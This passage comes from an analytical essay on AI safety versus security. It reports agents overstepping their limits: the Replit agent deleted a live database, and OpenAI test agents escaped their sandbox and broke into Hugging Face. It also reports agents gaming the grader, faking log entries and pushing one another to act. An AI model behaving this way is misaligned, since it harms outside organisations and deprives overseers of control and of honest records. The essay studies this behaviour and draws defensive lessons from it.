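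The deletion was possible because one database served both testing and live use, which Lemkin says he hadn't realised. Replit began giving each app two databases, a change that Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as initially in beta. Masad also promised better backups and a mode that lets customers plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr says the agent also gained access to the documentation it had lacked.

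According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. When a customer publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and waits for approval. Security engineers call this least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs, and it would have stopped a hijacked agent just as well as a confused one.

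The same loss is still possible. A customer can approve a bad change. The agent may also have written the published app, which writes to the live data. SaaStr says that the planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze either, because the agent can change code again once the customer goes back to the ordinary mode.

Lemkin's eleven warnings and Replit's access limit are two ways of imposing a rule, the first by instruction and the second by software. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, 2026) compares these approaches on three sets of test tasks for agents with narrow jobs, such as airline customer service. When the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions, in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks the agents broke rules that software could have enforced. For example, an agent might mistakenly cancel a flight that has already been flown, which software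 can prevent by checking the date before it accepts a cancellation. About 74 per cent of the rules were of a kind that software could enforce, and 95 per cent of those needed only simple checks. With software enforcing these rules, the agents finished at least as many tasks, perhaps because a blocked action prompted them to try something else.

A coding agent is harder to restrain this way, because it needs to do many different things and nobody can list all the harmful ones. Even so, a rule against touching the live database is easy to enforce.

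Hong and colleagues declined to sort their rules into safety and security. A rule that refunds above $50 need approval, for example, has the same wording whether an attacker tricks the agent into breaking it or the agent breaks it by mistake. They say that forcing each rule into one category "obscures more than it clarifies".

### Taking the attacker away

A counterfactual test can make intent precise. A harm is a safety failure if it would have happened without a hostile party, and a security failure if it would not. The Replit deletion involved no hostile party, so it counts as a safety failure. The GTG-1002 campaign counts as a security failure because Claude would not have broken into anybody's network without the operators.

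The test is harder to apply when an agent sometimes fails without being attacked. For example, an agent might cause harm in 1 per cent of ordinary runs and 30 per cent of attacked runs (both figures are invented). If attacks add failures without preventing any, the 30 per cent includes the 1 per cent that would have gone wrong anyway. The attack therefore made the difference in (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.30, or about 97 per cent, of the attacked runs that end in harm. An investigator who always blames the attacker will be wrong in one case out of 30, and the record of that case may contain no sign that the agent would have failed anyway.

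The company that runs the agent cares about the total, and for the total the answer depends on how often attackers turn up. The table covers 10,000 runs of the same imaginary agent.

| Attacked runs | Harmful runs | Harmful runs if every attack stopped | Harmful runs if the agent never erred by itself | Harmful runs if access limits blocked nine harmful actions in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129 | 100 | 29 | About 13 |
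| 1,000 | 390 | 100 | 290 | 39 |

With 100 attacked runs, a perfect defence against attackers would leave most of the harm, even though almost every attacked run that went wrong was a security failure. The two sources cause equal harm at about 345 attacked runs. In both rows, access limits prevent more harm than a complete cure for either problem, but only because the invented limit blocks a large share of harmful actions. If it blocked half, it would prevent less harm than the better cure in each row.

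Accidents involving AI agents are unusual because investigators can often rerun the agent. They could give it the same task many times, with and without the suspicious text, and compare the failure rates. The difference would show how much the text contributed, provided they have kept the model, tools and inputs as they were at the time of the accident.

They also have to decide what to put in the attacker's place. Consider again the overly trusting assistant that sends out the salary file because of an instruction in an email. If an outsider planted the email and we remove it, the harm disappears, so the incident counts as a security failure. If we instead replace the outsider with a colleague who misaddressed his email, the harm still happens, so the incident counts as a safety failure. The first version of the test is right for deciding whom to blame, while the second is more useful to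 a developer deciding what to repair.

### Jokers, the reckless and the unknown

Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area here, but they class gradient-based attacks as clearly adversarial. In these attacks, a program uses calculations from inside a model to search for text that will make the model misbehave, and nobody does that without meaning to break it. The people who goaded Tay are harder to classify. Rescorla's two versions again give different answers in such a case, because a joker may type exactly what an attacker would type without wishing anyone harm.

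Intent also comes in degrees. Rescorla discusses companies that tune a chatbot to keep people talking, which can harm some of them. The companies may not want to hurt anyone, but they may choose to ignore evidence that they are doing so. Criminal law calls this recklessness and places it between accident and purpose. Dividing by intent leaves only accident and attack, but "accident" understates the reckless company's responsibility and "attack" suggests a plan that may not exist.

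Often nobody knows the intent, as with the developer of postmark-mcp. Whatever the cause, a company with a missing database has to stop the agent, restore the data and cut off access right away. The cause matters more later, when somebody has to decide whether to change every password, search for other damage and warn other companies. Mistaking an error for an attack can waste much of that effort, while the opposite mistake can let an attack continue.

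### When the model is the adversary

The intent distinction assumes that only people have intentions. Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, challenges that assumption. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives under safety, along with software malfunctions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explicitly excludes the model, defining security as preventing intentional harm by malicious actors "other than the model itself". This keeps safety and security separate. But a model that deliberately hides what it is doing from its developers is much more like a dishonest employee than a faulty brake, and a person watching for faults may not think to look for concealment.

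In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, sort the risks of very capable AI into four areas according to which actor, if any, has bad intent.

- Misuse is a user's deliberate use of the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, such as a hacker getting help with an attack on infrastructure.
- In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Their example is a system that gives confident answers it knows to be wrong, and that human overseers fail to catch.
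- Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realising it. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks come from many people, organisations and AI systems acting on each other, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Lin and colleagues divide the field this way so that each area contains problems with similar remedies. They propose to counter misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from bad actors, through securing the weights, vetting users and monitoring requests. For misalignment, they propose better supervision and training, backed by access control and monitoring in case those fail. This second line of defence treats the model as an "untrusted insider", a term from computer security for an employee who already has a pass to the building and may be working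 against the company. So although they class misalignment as safety, its remedies include a good deal of security.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their programme because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can make severe harm from them very unlikely. They still recommend measures against mistakes: more capable models, gradual release, checks on each action, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. They leave out structural risks because developers can rarely fix them alone. They warn that the areas overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper, it called the third area "accidents" instead of mistakes.

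Whether the Replit agent's deletion counts as misalignment or a mistake depends heavily on the word "knowingly". The agent had the freeze instructions in front of it and changed things anyway, which points to misalignment. But by its own account its queries had come back empty, so it may have thought the database was empty. It could then have knowingly broken an order without knowing that it was destroying months of work, and its confession can't settle whether it did. Shah and colleagues' definition of a mistake depends on whether the agent knew about the harm. They use "know" very broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias that training has left in a model, so they might count the deletion as misalignment even if the agent never weighed the consequences.

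Replit didn't have to settle whether its agent was mistaken or misaligned. Keeping the agent out of the live database protects customers in both cases, at least until an agent is capable enough to look for a way around the barrier. The difference then matters again, for the same reason that Alice's checksum fails against Eve. A mistaken agent stops when it is blocked, while a misaligned one may try another way in.

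### What a defender learns from each distinction

Applied to the cases so far, the directional and intent distinctions seldom give the same simple answer.

| Case | By direction | By intent |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's use of Claude | Security, if the guardrail is an asset, then safety | Security |
| The dating apps | Safety | Security |
| EchoLeak, in an attacker's hands | Security, then safety | Security |
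| The 250 planted documents, from a real attacker | Security, then safety | Security |
| The model trained on insecure code | Security, then safety | Safety |
| The postmark-mcp package | Depends on the boundary | Security, if the copying was deliberate |
| The Replit deletion | Safety, if the database is outside the system | Safety |

The intent column is shorter and needs no decision about the system boundary. It's also more useful for testing a system, since an average over ordinary runs is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The Eticas taxonomy separates attacks from unintentional failures on the grounds that threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) and quality assurance are "different disciplines".

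Intent is a poor guide to what an agent should be allowed to do. Rescorla traces safety and security failures of AI models to the same unpredictability. A wrong answer and a wrong deletion are both faulty output, with different consequences. He mentions a Meta employee working on safety and alignment whose agent tried to delete all her messages. He says the best current practice for agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do, which applies even when nobody is attacking. A company can therefore set access limits before deciding whether it fears accidents or attackers.

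Dividing by direction is better than dividing by intent for noticing who gets hurt. The studio behind the dating apps did not damage Claude or Anthropic's servers or data. A team assigned to protect the company's own assets could have done its job perfectly and never noticed the people who were paying to talk to invented personas. Asking what the system does to outsiders directs attention to them. Intent is also useful to know, because a studio that meant to deceive them will probably come back under another name.

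Some choices need the finer division that Shah and colleagues make. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning models plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, because a model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want something terrible. They think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle, and recommend making models harder to subvert, limiting what a misaligned model could do, and above all good governance. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, and they don't measure the size of the effect. But a developer who assigns misalignment to a safety team and misuse to a security team could make progress on one at the expense of the other without either team noticing.

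## Agents break into other organisations: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The Replit agent deleted the data of the customer it was working for. A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test and runs a website where many developers share AI models and datasets. No human told the agents to do this, and OpenAI found out only a week after the break-in ended.

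### The test

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. The other was a research model of about the same size that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both took a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a specified flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test on isolated virtual computers. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so it could see what the models could do without them.

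Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) cite the test makers' estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used to reach the flag in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. The three investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts.

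On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It intended them to work alone, but the next day some of them started leaving messages for each other on an internal server that they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. Some of the agents also got out of their test environment and onto the public internet.

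### What they reached, and who noticed

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next day agents got into the production servers that run Hugging Face's live service, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join, bringing the total to about 700. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected the company's internal credentials and some private data, and copied four private code collections. They also altered one private code collection, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

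Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the METR team couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had run from start to finish. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in itself, through monitoring software that uses language models to sort real alarms from noise. The company had pieced together what happened from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose AI it was.

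Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their requests were full of real attack commands, and the models' guardrails blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. "The attacker was bound by no usage policy," it complained. The developer had turned off its own filters for a test, but Hugging Face supposed that somebody had either jailbroken a commercial model or used an open one without restrictions.

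OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the break-in indirectly. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. On 19 July an alarm alerted it to odd behaviour on its own servers. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while investigating the break-in, which Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced this the next day.

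### One break-in, two correct descriptions

Willison's phrase "accidental attack" sounds like a contradiction, but each word is right from one side.

An intruder entered Hugging Face's network, took credentials and read private data. Staff could describe and repair the damage without knowing who was responsible, and their disclosure reads much as it would have if a criminal gang had been behind the attack. If the system is Hugging Face, the harm came from outside it, so this was a security failure.

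OpenAI built the agents, gave them a task and lost control of them, and they harmed another company. Nobody had attacked OpenAI, whether by planting an instruction in an email, jailbreaking the model or tampering with a tool. If the system is OpenAI's agents, the system harmed its environment, which makes the same event a safety failure.

The victims of the GTG-1002 campaign could also call it a security breach, while Claude's part in it was a safety failure. But a human adversary started that campaign, whereas the Hugging Face break-in traces back to OpenAI's test and, before that, to OpenAI's training.

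A third group of events fits neither description well. The agents brought down OpenAI's own software server on 4 July, and by 19 July they had administrator rights over one of its research clusters (a group of linked machines). If the system is only the models, OpenAI's servers are part of the world, and this was another safety failure. If the system is OpenAI's whole research operation, it was damaging itself, and the distinction between protecting the world and protecting the system doesn't cover that case.

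OpenAI changed its description of the incident over the summer. OpenAI (2026) filed its first statement, on 21 July, under "Security" and called the event a "security incident". In its 26 August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it described misalignment and a "warning shot" showing that people could really lose control of such models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

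### Warnings that looked like ordinary security alerts

The first description may have led OpenAI to miss its best chances to prevent the break-in. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board, and also saw cases of agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that nobody needed to stop it. After the outage of 4 July the security team discovered that agents had made themselves administrators of the server. The team took the usual steps after a break-in, closing the route the agents had used, cancelling their credentials, telling the software's maker about the flaw and rebuilding the server, which also happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day or so the agents had a new board.

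The test itself was the danger in this incident, although a security team that traces suspicious traffic to a colleague's test can usually be relieved that there is no intruder. The repairs of early July dealt with a flaw in a server but did not address why the models kept looking for flaws.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the episode as a series of missed signals. OpenAI admits that some of them should have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Any large organisation whose teams don't talk to each other could miss signals this way, and OpenAI doesn't blame the words "safety" and "security". But it says that behaviour like this does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take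 specialists from both fields.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they didn't need Hugging Face to get their flags. But some had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the program marking their answers would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. They looked for a way to fool the marking program, and hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would show them how the program worked. Wijk and colleagues found that this was the main motive, ahead of stealing answers.

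OpenAI had never switched on such a check. An agent could have submitted the flag it had calculated and received full marks, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

The METR team had AI tools read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour to identify each agent's motives. The tools could attribute several motives to the same agent.

| Reason the agent gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
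|---|---|
| Information about the marker, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the second row and calls looking up solutions a primary cause of the incident. METR's reading better explains the behaviour of agents that were already confident their task had no solution to look up.

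Wanting a good mark does not explain all of the agents' behaviour. Several ran experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own result, because the findings would help the others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after others pressed it. OpenAI suspects that this kind of cooperation came from training that rewarded models for working as a team.

Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and the training process gave it a high score. OpenAI's later review found that agents tried to probe the surrounding computers more often as one of the training runs that produced the research model went on. Nobody deliberately trained the model to do this, just as nobody deliberately trained Nazi sympathies into the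 model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code.

### Whether an agent can be an attacker

In July most accounts assumed the agents had meant no harm. OpenAI said they had acted without malicious intent and were trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune went further and wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

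The transcripts published in August make Fortune's version hard to believe. They include the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Another decided not to run code on Hugging Face's machines without approval, then went ahead when a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

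This is better evidence than the Replit agent's confession, because the agents wrote it before acting and without anyone asking for an explanation. However, the METR team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had powered roughly one in twenty of the agents involved. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. They could not question the research model. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public details, although the team says it lost nothing important to its conclusions.

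If the agents did know that they had no permission, their lack of malice matters little in deciding whether they were attackers. Most burglars feel no ill will towards the householder, but security staff still call them attackers because they knowingly take what they have no right to. On this evidence, the agents were adversaries of Hugging Face in the security engineer's sense too.

The alternative is to call the break-in an accident, but Google DeepMind's category of misalignment fits better than either label. The intent distinction seems to require "accident" when no person meant harm. That puts 700 agents sharing the work of breaking into a company for two days in the same class as a car that fails to see a pedestrian.

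Calling the agents attackers has the drawback of drawing attention away from the people involved. No court can try a model as it would a burglar, and OpenAI made all the decisions that a person could have made differently. It rewarded the cheating, set impossible tasks, turned off the filters and restarted the test after the July outage.

The agents were also adversaries of OpenAI, in a limited way. At least 20 per cent of those whose transcripts METR examined showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions. About 7 per cent faked some entries, apparently as small tests of the technique. Their target was the automatic marker, and OpenAI says there was little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

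### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July it reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest case dated from April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review on 23 July and suspended all its hacking tests the same day, identified the three cases by 24 July, and told the organisations on 27 July.

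According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic blamed the breaches on a "configuration error" that had left these models connected to the open internet, so they did not have to break out of anything. All three were doing hacking exercises and wrongly assumed that the systems they were attacking were part of the simulation.

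That makes no difference to the three organisations, since a stranger got into their computers either way. The direction of harm was also the same as in OpenAI's case, from a system under test to outsiders. The cases differ from OpenAI's in intent. A model that hacks a target it believes is part of an exercise is doing what its developers asked, but is mistaken about where the exercise ends, a mistake the person who configured the test had already made. Correcting the configuration would probably have prevented all three breaches, whereas OpenAI had repaired its server in July and the agents found another way out. However, Anthropic is the source for what its models assumed, and no METR team has published an account of these transcripts.

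Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it could have blamed its testing partner, since the models were interacting with a third party's test environment.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public list of AI incidents. Its entry on these breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes a malfunction, caused by misconfigured tests, that led to unauthorised access. The entry combines a safety engineering term, "malfunction", with a security engineering term, "unauthorised access", and its title uses both "security" and "safety". An AI system writes these entries and the OECD says that they do not represent its official views, so the mixture is evidence of common usage rather than of policy. The word "malfunction" is doubtful, because the models seem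 to have worked as designed and the people who set up the tests misconfigured them.

### What the companies changed

The measures fall into four groups. Hugging Face, as the victim, could use three of them.

| Kind of measure | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely; trains them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their permissions on long tasks | None, since it did not build the agents |
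| Containment | Runs risky code on isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls; has cut back internet access for research | Closed the flaws that let the agents in; tightened the controls on its server clusters |
| Monitoring | Uses software that reads its stronger models' reasoning during training and tests with tools, and alerts staff | Sends serious alarms to a responder within minutes, on any day of the week |
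| Access | Locked away the research model's weights and further restricted access to others | Cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials |

The attacker in the Hugging Face incident used familiar techniques, although its speed and independence were new. Containment, monitoring and access limits are ordinary security work and would also help against human intruders. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for network defenders, makes this point about the incident. It recommends isolating whatever runs code, applying least privilege, using short-lived credentials, and monitoring machine accounts.

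Companies normally use network controls to keep strangers out, but OpenAI needed them to keep its own models in. This is Google DeepMind's "untrusted insider" approach.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it improved those monitors after studying the incident. The method also depends on models continuing to write down what they are about to do. The agents in July did so freely, even while trying to falsify the record of their actions.

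OpenAI's evidence on instructions is encouraging but incomplete. It built a new test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get in ChatGPT. But in July a single agent posted the first credentials, and hundreds then acted on them. If agents can still recruit each other, break-ins may not fall a hundredfold even when the number of agents willing to start an attack does. This is presumably why OpenAI is also training them to distrust strangers.

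OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned run. It is also changing its incident procedures. Staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, responders traced an alarm to a test and let the test continue.

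### The four questions

OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face and OpenAI's own servers. At the start they received no hostile input from outside, but once the board existed they took instructions from each other, much as Copilot could have taken instructions from a stranger's email.

No person involved was hostile to anyone. The agents acted against Hugging Face's interests to learn about a grading program, and against OpenAI's interests by trying to deceive that program. The users whose exposed credentials they used were bystanders.

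Hugging Face lost confidentiality, and some integrity, because the agents ran their own commands on its machines and altered private code. It reported no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI lost the availability of a server on 4 July and the integrity of several systems. These losses began when models ignored the limits of their task, a failure that does not clearly count as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

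Cancelling credentials and rebuilding machines ended the intrusion at Hugging Face but did not stop the agents. They returned to OpenAI's internal network after 13 July and continued there until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July.

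## Widening confidentiality, integrity and availability to cover behaviour

Security engineers could deal with failures like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in by adding a fourth property to confidentiality, integrity and availability: that the model behaves as it should. A misbehaving agent would then be a security failure whether the harm went from the system to the world or from the world to the system, and whether or not anyone intended it. This would remove much of the argument about direction and intent.

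### Parker's hexad

Donn Parker proposed an earlier extension of the triad in the 1990s, adding possession, authenticity and utility to form what is now known as the Parkerian hexad. *Toward a New Framework for Information Security* describes a loss scenario for each of the six elements. Possession means control of the data, which a company loses when a thief takes an encrypted disk, even if he never reads it. Authenticity means that the data really comes from its stated source. Utility means that the owner can use the data. A company that encrypts its files and then loses the key still has the files but cannot use them.

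Possession fits a stolen AI model fairly well, because a developer whose weights have been copied has lost exclusive control of them whether or not the thief can run the model. Still, the hexad never displaced the triad. In *Possession*, a master's thesis on Parker's scheme, Otto calls the triad a popular model to this day. A contributor to the forum of ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, gave the usual reason when he argued that authenticity is a kind of integrity and that files nobody can decrypt are unavailable. Engineers will probably adopt a new property only if it describes a loss that the old ones can't.

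### What recent frameworks add

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025 edition) is a taxonomy of attacks on AI published by NIST, the US standards institute. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which is to break a system's availability, integrity or privacy (the field's usual word for confidentiality). For generative models, which produce text or images, it adds a fourth goal, "misuse enablement", where the attacker tries to get round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, such as safety training or standing instructions.

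NIST's category deliberately leaves open which misuse the owner is trying to prevent. It covers the operators of GTG-1002, who had to use prompts to get around Claude's refusals, but hardly covers the studio behind the dating apps, which had no guardrail to defeat. NIST has therefore added the guardrail to the list of things to protect, but not the people the guardrail protects.

Cisco's framework, by Chang and colleagues, includes "ensuring AI accountability" in its definition of AI security. They reason that people now lend agents their own permissions and resources, so somebody must be able to see, audit and control what the agents do. Because the definition requires control, an agent that its owner can't restrain doesn't meet it, even if nobody has attacked the agent. But Chang and colleagues still put ethical and reliable behaviour under AI safety.

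Ghosh and colleagues add authenticity and non-repudiation to the triad and abbreviate the five properties to CIAAN. Non-repudiation means that nobody can later deny having done something. For agents, authenticity fails when a system gives an agent tools or memory without checking its identity, and non-repudiation fails when there are no reliable logs for tracing a harmful action to its source. They reserve the term "security" for protection against adversaries, so an agent's mistakes that no adversary caused remain a safety matter.

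These frameworks extend security to cover who may use a system, what they may use it for, and whether anyone can trace and stop what it does. None of these additions covers the behaviour of the model that praised Nazis after learning to write insecure code. To count that as a security failure, engineers would have to reinterpret integrity or add a property for behaviour.

### Two meanings of integrity

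A thing has integrity in the narrow sense if nobody has changed it without permission, and in the broad sense if it does what it is meant to do.

The model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code has its integrity intact in the narrow sense. The researchers were entitled to change its weights, nobody else did, and a checksum recorded at the end of training would still match the file. But the model also gives deceptive answers and dangerous medical advice, which nobody training a coding assistant would want, so its integrity has failed in the broad sense. Conversely, an employee who removes a backdoor without permission restores the model's integrity in the broad sense but violates it in the narrow one.

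"Integrity" has both a narrow and a broad meaning. *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, defines it narrowly as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. The digital rights organisation Access Now quotes a definition that also covers accidental changes. It says the most relevant integrity problem for language models is their tendency to confidently produce wrong answers, which can happen without an intruder.

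The broad meaning of "integrity" originated outside AI. The security writer Bruce Schneier describes both meanings for data in *The Age of Integrity* (2025). Deleting allergy notes from a patient's medical record is an attack on integrity in the narrow sense. The broad sense requires data to be correct from collection to deletion, and honest mistakes can also violate it. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025) calls the "undo" button a primitive integrity measure. Decades earlier, Jonsson and Olovsson's *Security in a Dependability Perspective* noted that database engineers used "integrity" for both the accuracy of data and the actions of authorised people.

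A model's weights can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way a patient's record can, because they are numbers that don't describe anything in particular. If integrity is taken broadly to include accuracy, then assessing a model's integrity requires judging its output, so the term comes to cover the model's behaviour.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* accepts this. It says that integrity measures prevent responses from being incorrect or unreliable as well as tampered with, and argues that the triad still suits both safety and security problems. Vassilev and colleagues take a position in between. They define an integrity violation as an attacker's interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives", so the test is how the system behaves, but an attacker has to be the cause. Their index lists "Misaligned Outputs" under integrity,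 but the text under that heading is about attackers who plant instructions in what a model reads. They explicitly exclude from their scope flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. The behaviour of the model trained on insecure code would therefore not count as an integrity violation, however bad it was.

Several surveys of AI agents take the same middle position. *SoK* (2026; short for "systematisation of knowledge") lists the integrity of an agent's behaviour among the assets to protect, meaning the agent follows its intended policies and not an attacker's instructions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) divides integrity into several kinds. An agent has "goal integrity" if it pursues its authorised objective "without adversarial redirection". It has "action and authorization integrity" if its actions stay within its authority, including when agents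 pass tasks and permissions to each other. This second definition doesn't mention an attacker, so OpenAI's agents lost this kind of integrity when they recruited one another to break into Hugging Face.

### Keeping harm out and behaving well

In the mid-1990s, when security and reliability specialists were each trying to treat the other's subject as part of their own, the computer engineers Jonsson and Olovsson separated two views of a computer system. The preventive view concerns keeping unwanted influences from the environment out of the system, while the behavioural view concerns how the system influences its environment.

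The distinction between preventive and behavioural properties is very close to the directional distinction, but Jonsson and Olovsson found that it divides the triad. Integrity is preventive, because they define it as preventing unauthorised change. Availability and confidentiality are behavioural, because availability describes whether the system serves the people it is supposed to serve, and confidentiality describes whether it refuses everybody else. Two of the three classic properties have therefore always been about what a system does, which makes it less strange to add another behavioural property.

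They call the people a system is supposed to serve Users and everybody else Non-users, including authorised people who abuse their authority. They define confidentiality to include preventing unauthorised use of the system as well as the disclosure of secrets. By these definitions, the operators of GTG-1002 became Non-users when they used Claude to attack other organisations, and Claude's help was a confidentiality failure even though it revealed none of Anthropic's secrets. NIST's fourth goal would then be a part of confidentiality that most people had forgotten.

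Jonsson and Olovsson also describe how an outside cause leads to harm in a system. A fault is an event that puts the system into a bad state, which they call an error. A failure happens only when the error reaches the system's boundary and the service departs from its specification. In one of their examples, which resembles the later postmark-mcp package, an attacker plants a program in a user's account that sends the attacker a copy of every email the user writes to a certain person. Prevention fails when the attacker plants the program, but the system's behaviour doesn't fail until the program copies the first email.

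By this reasoning, a system with faults and errors can still be completely dependable, provided they never lead to a failure. A model with a backdoor behaves well if the trigger never comes up, even though it has been breached, while the model trained on insecure code behaves badly without any breach. No single score can describe both models well, which is a good reason to assess prevention and behaviour separately.

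Jonsson and Olovsson narrowed security to preventing intentional faults, rather than widening it to cover behaviour, and used "dependability" as the general term for a system that delivers what its specification promises. They did this partly so that engineers could treat a failure with the same methods whether an intruder or a broken component had caused it. Ghosh and colleagues use "safety" as the general term instead, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) uses "trustworthiness", with confidentiality, integrity and availability together forming one of its six dimensions. Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, makes security the foundation but leaves it to AI safety to ensure that systems operate as intended.

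### Intent preservation

The most direct proposal for a security property of behaviour is "intent preservation", which Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft put forward in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026). They observe that an action can show no sign of an attack and stay within an agent's permissions, yet still be wrong for that agent. For example, a security assistant may reasonably analyse a malicious prompt, but a travel planner should not follow one.

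An agent preserves intent if its behaviour stays consistent with the purpose and limits of its deployment. Copty and colleagues take these from the organisation's policies, the agent's role, and the developer's instructions and configuration. If these sources conflict, the organisation's policies override the role, and the role overrides the developer's instructions and configuration. Software turns the sources into a profile, P, which lists the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibitions.

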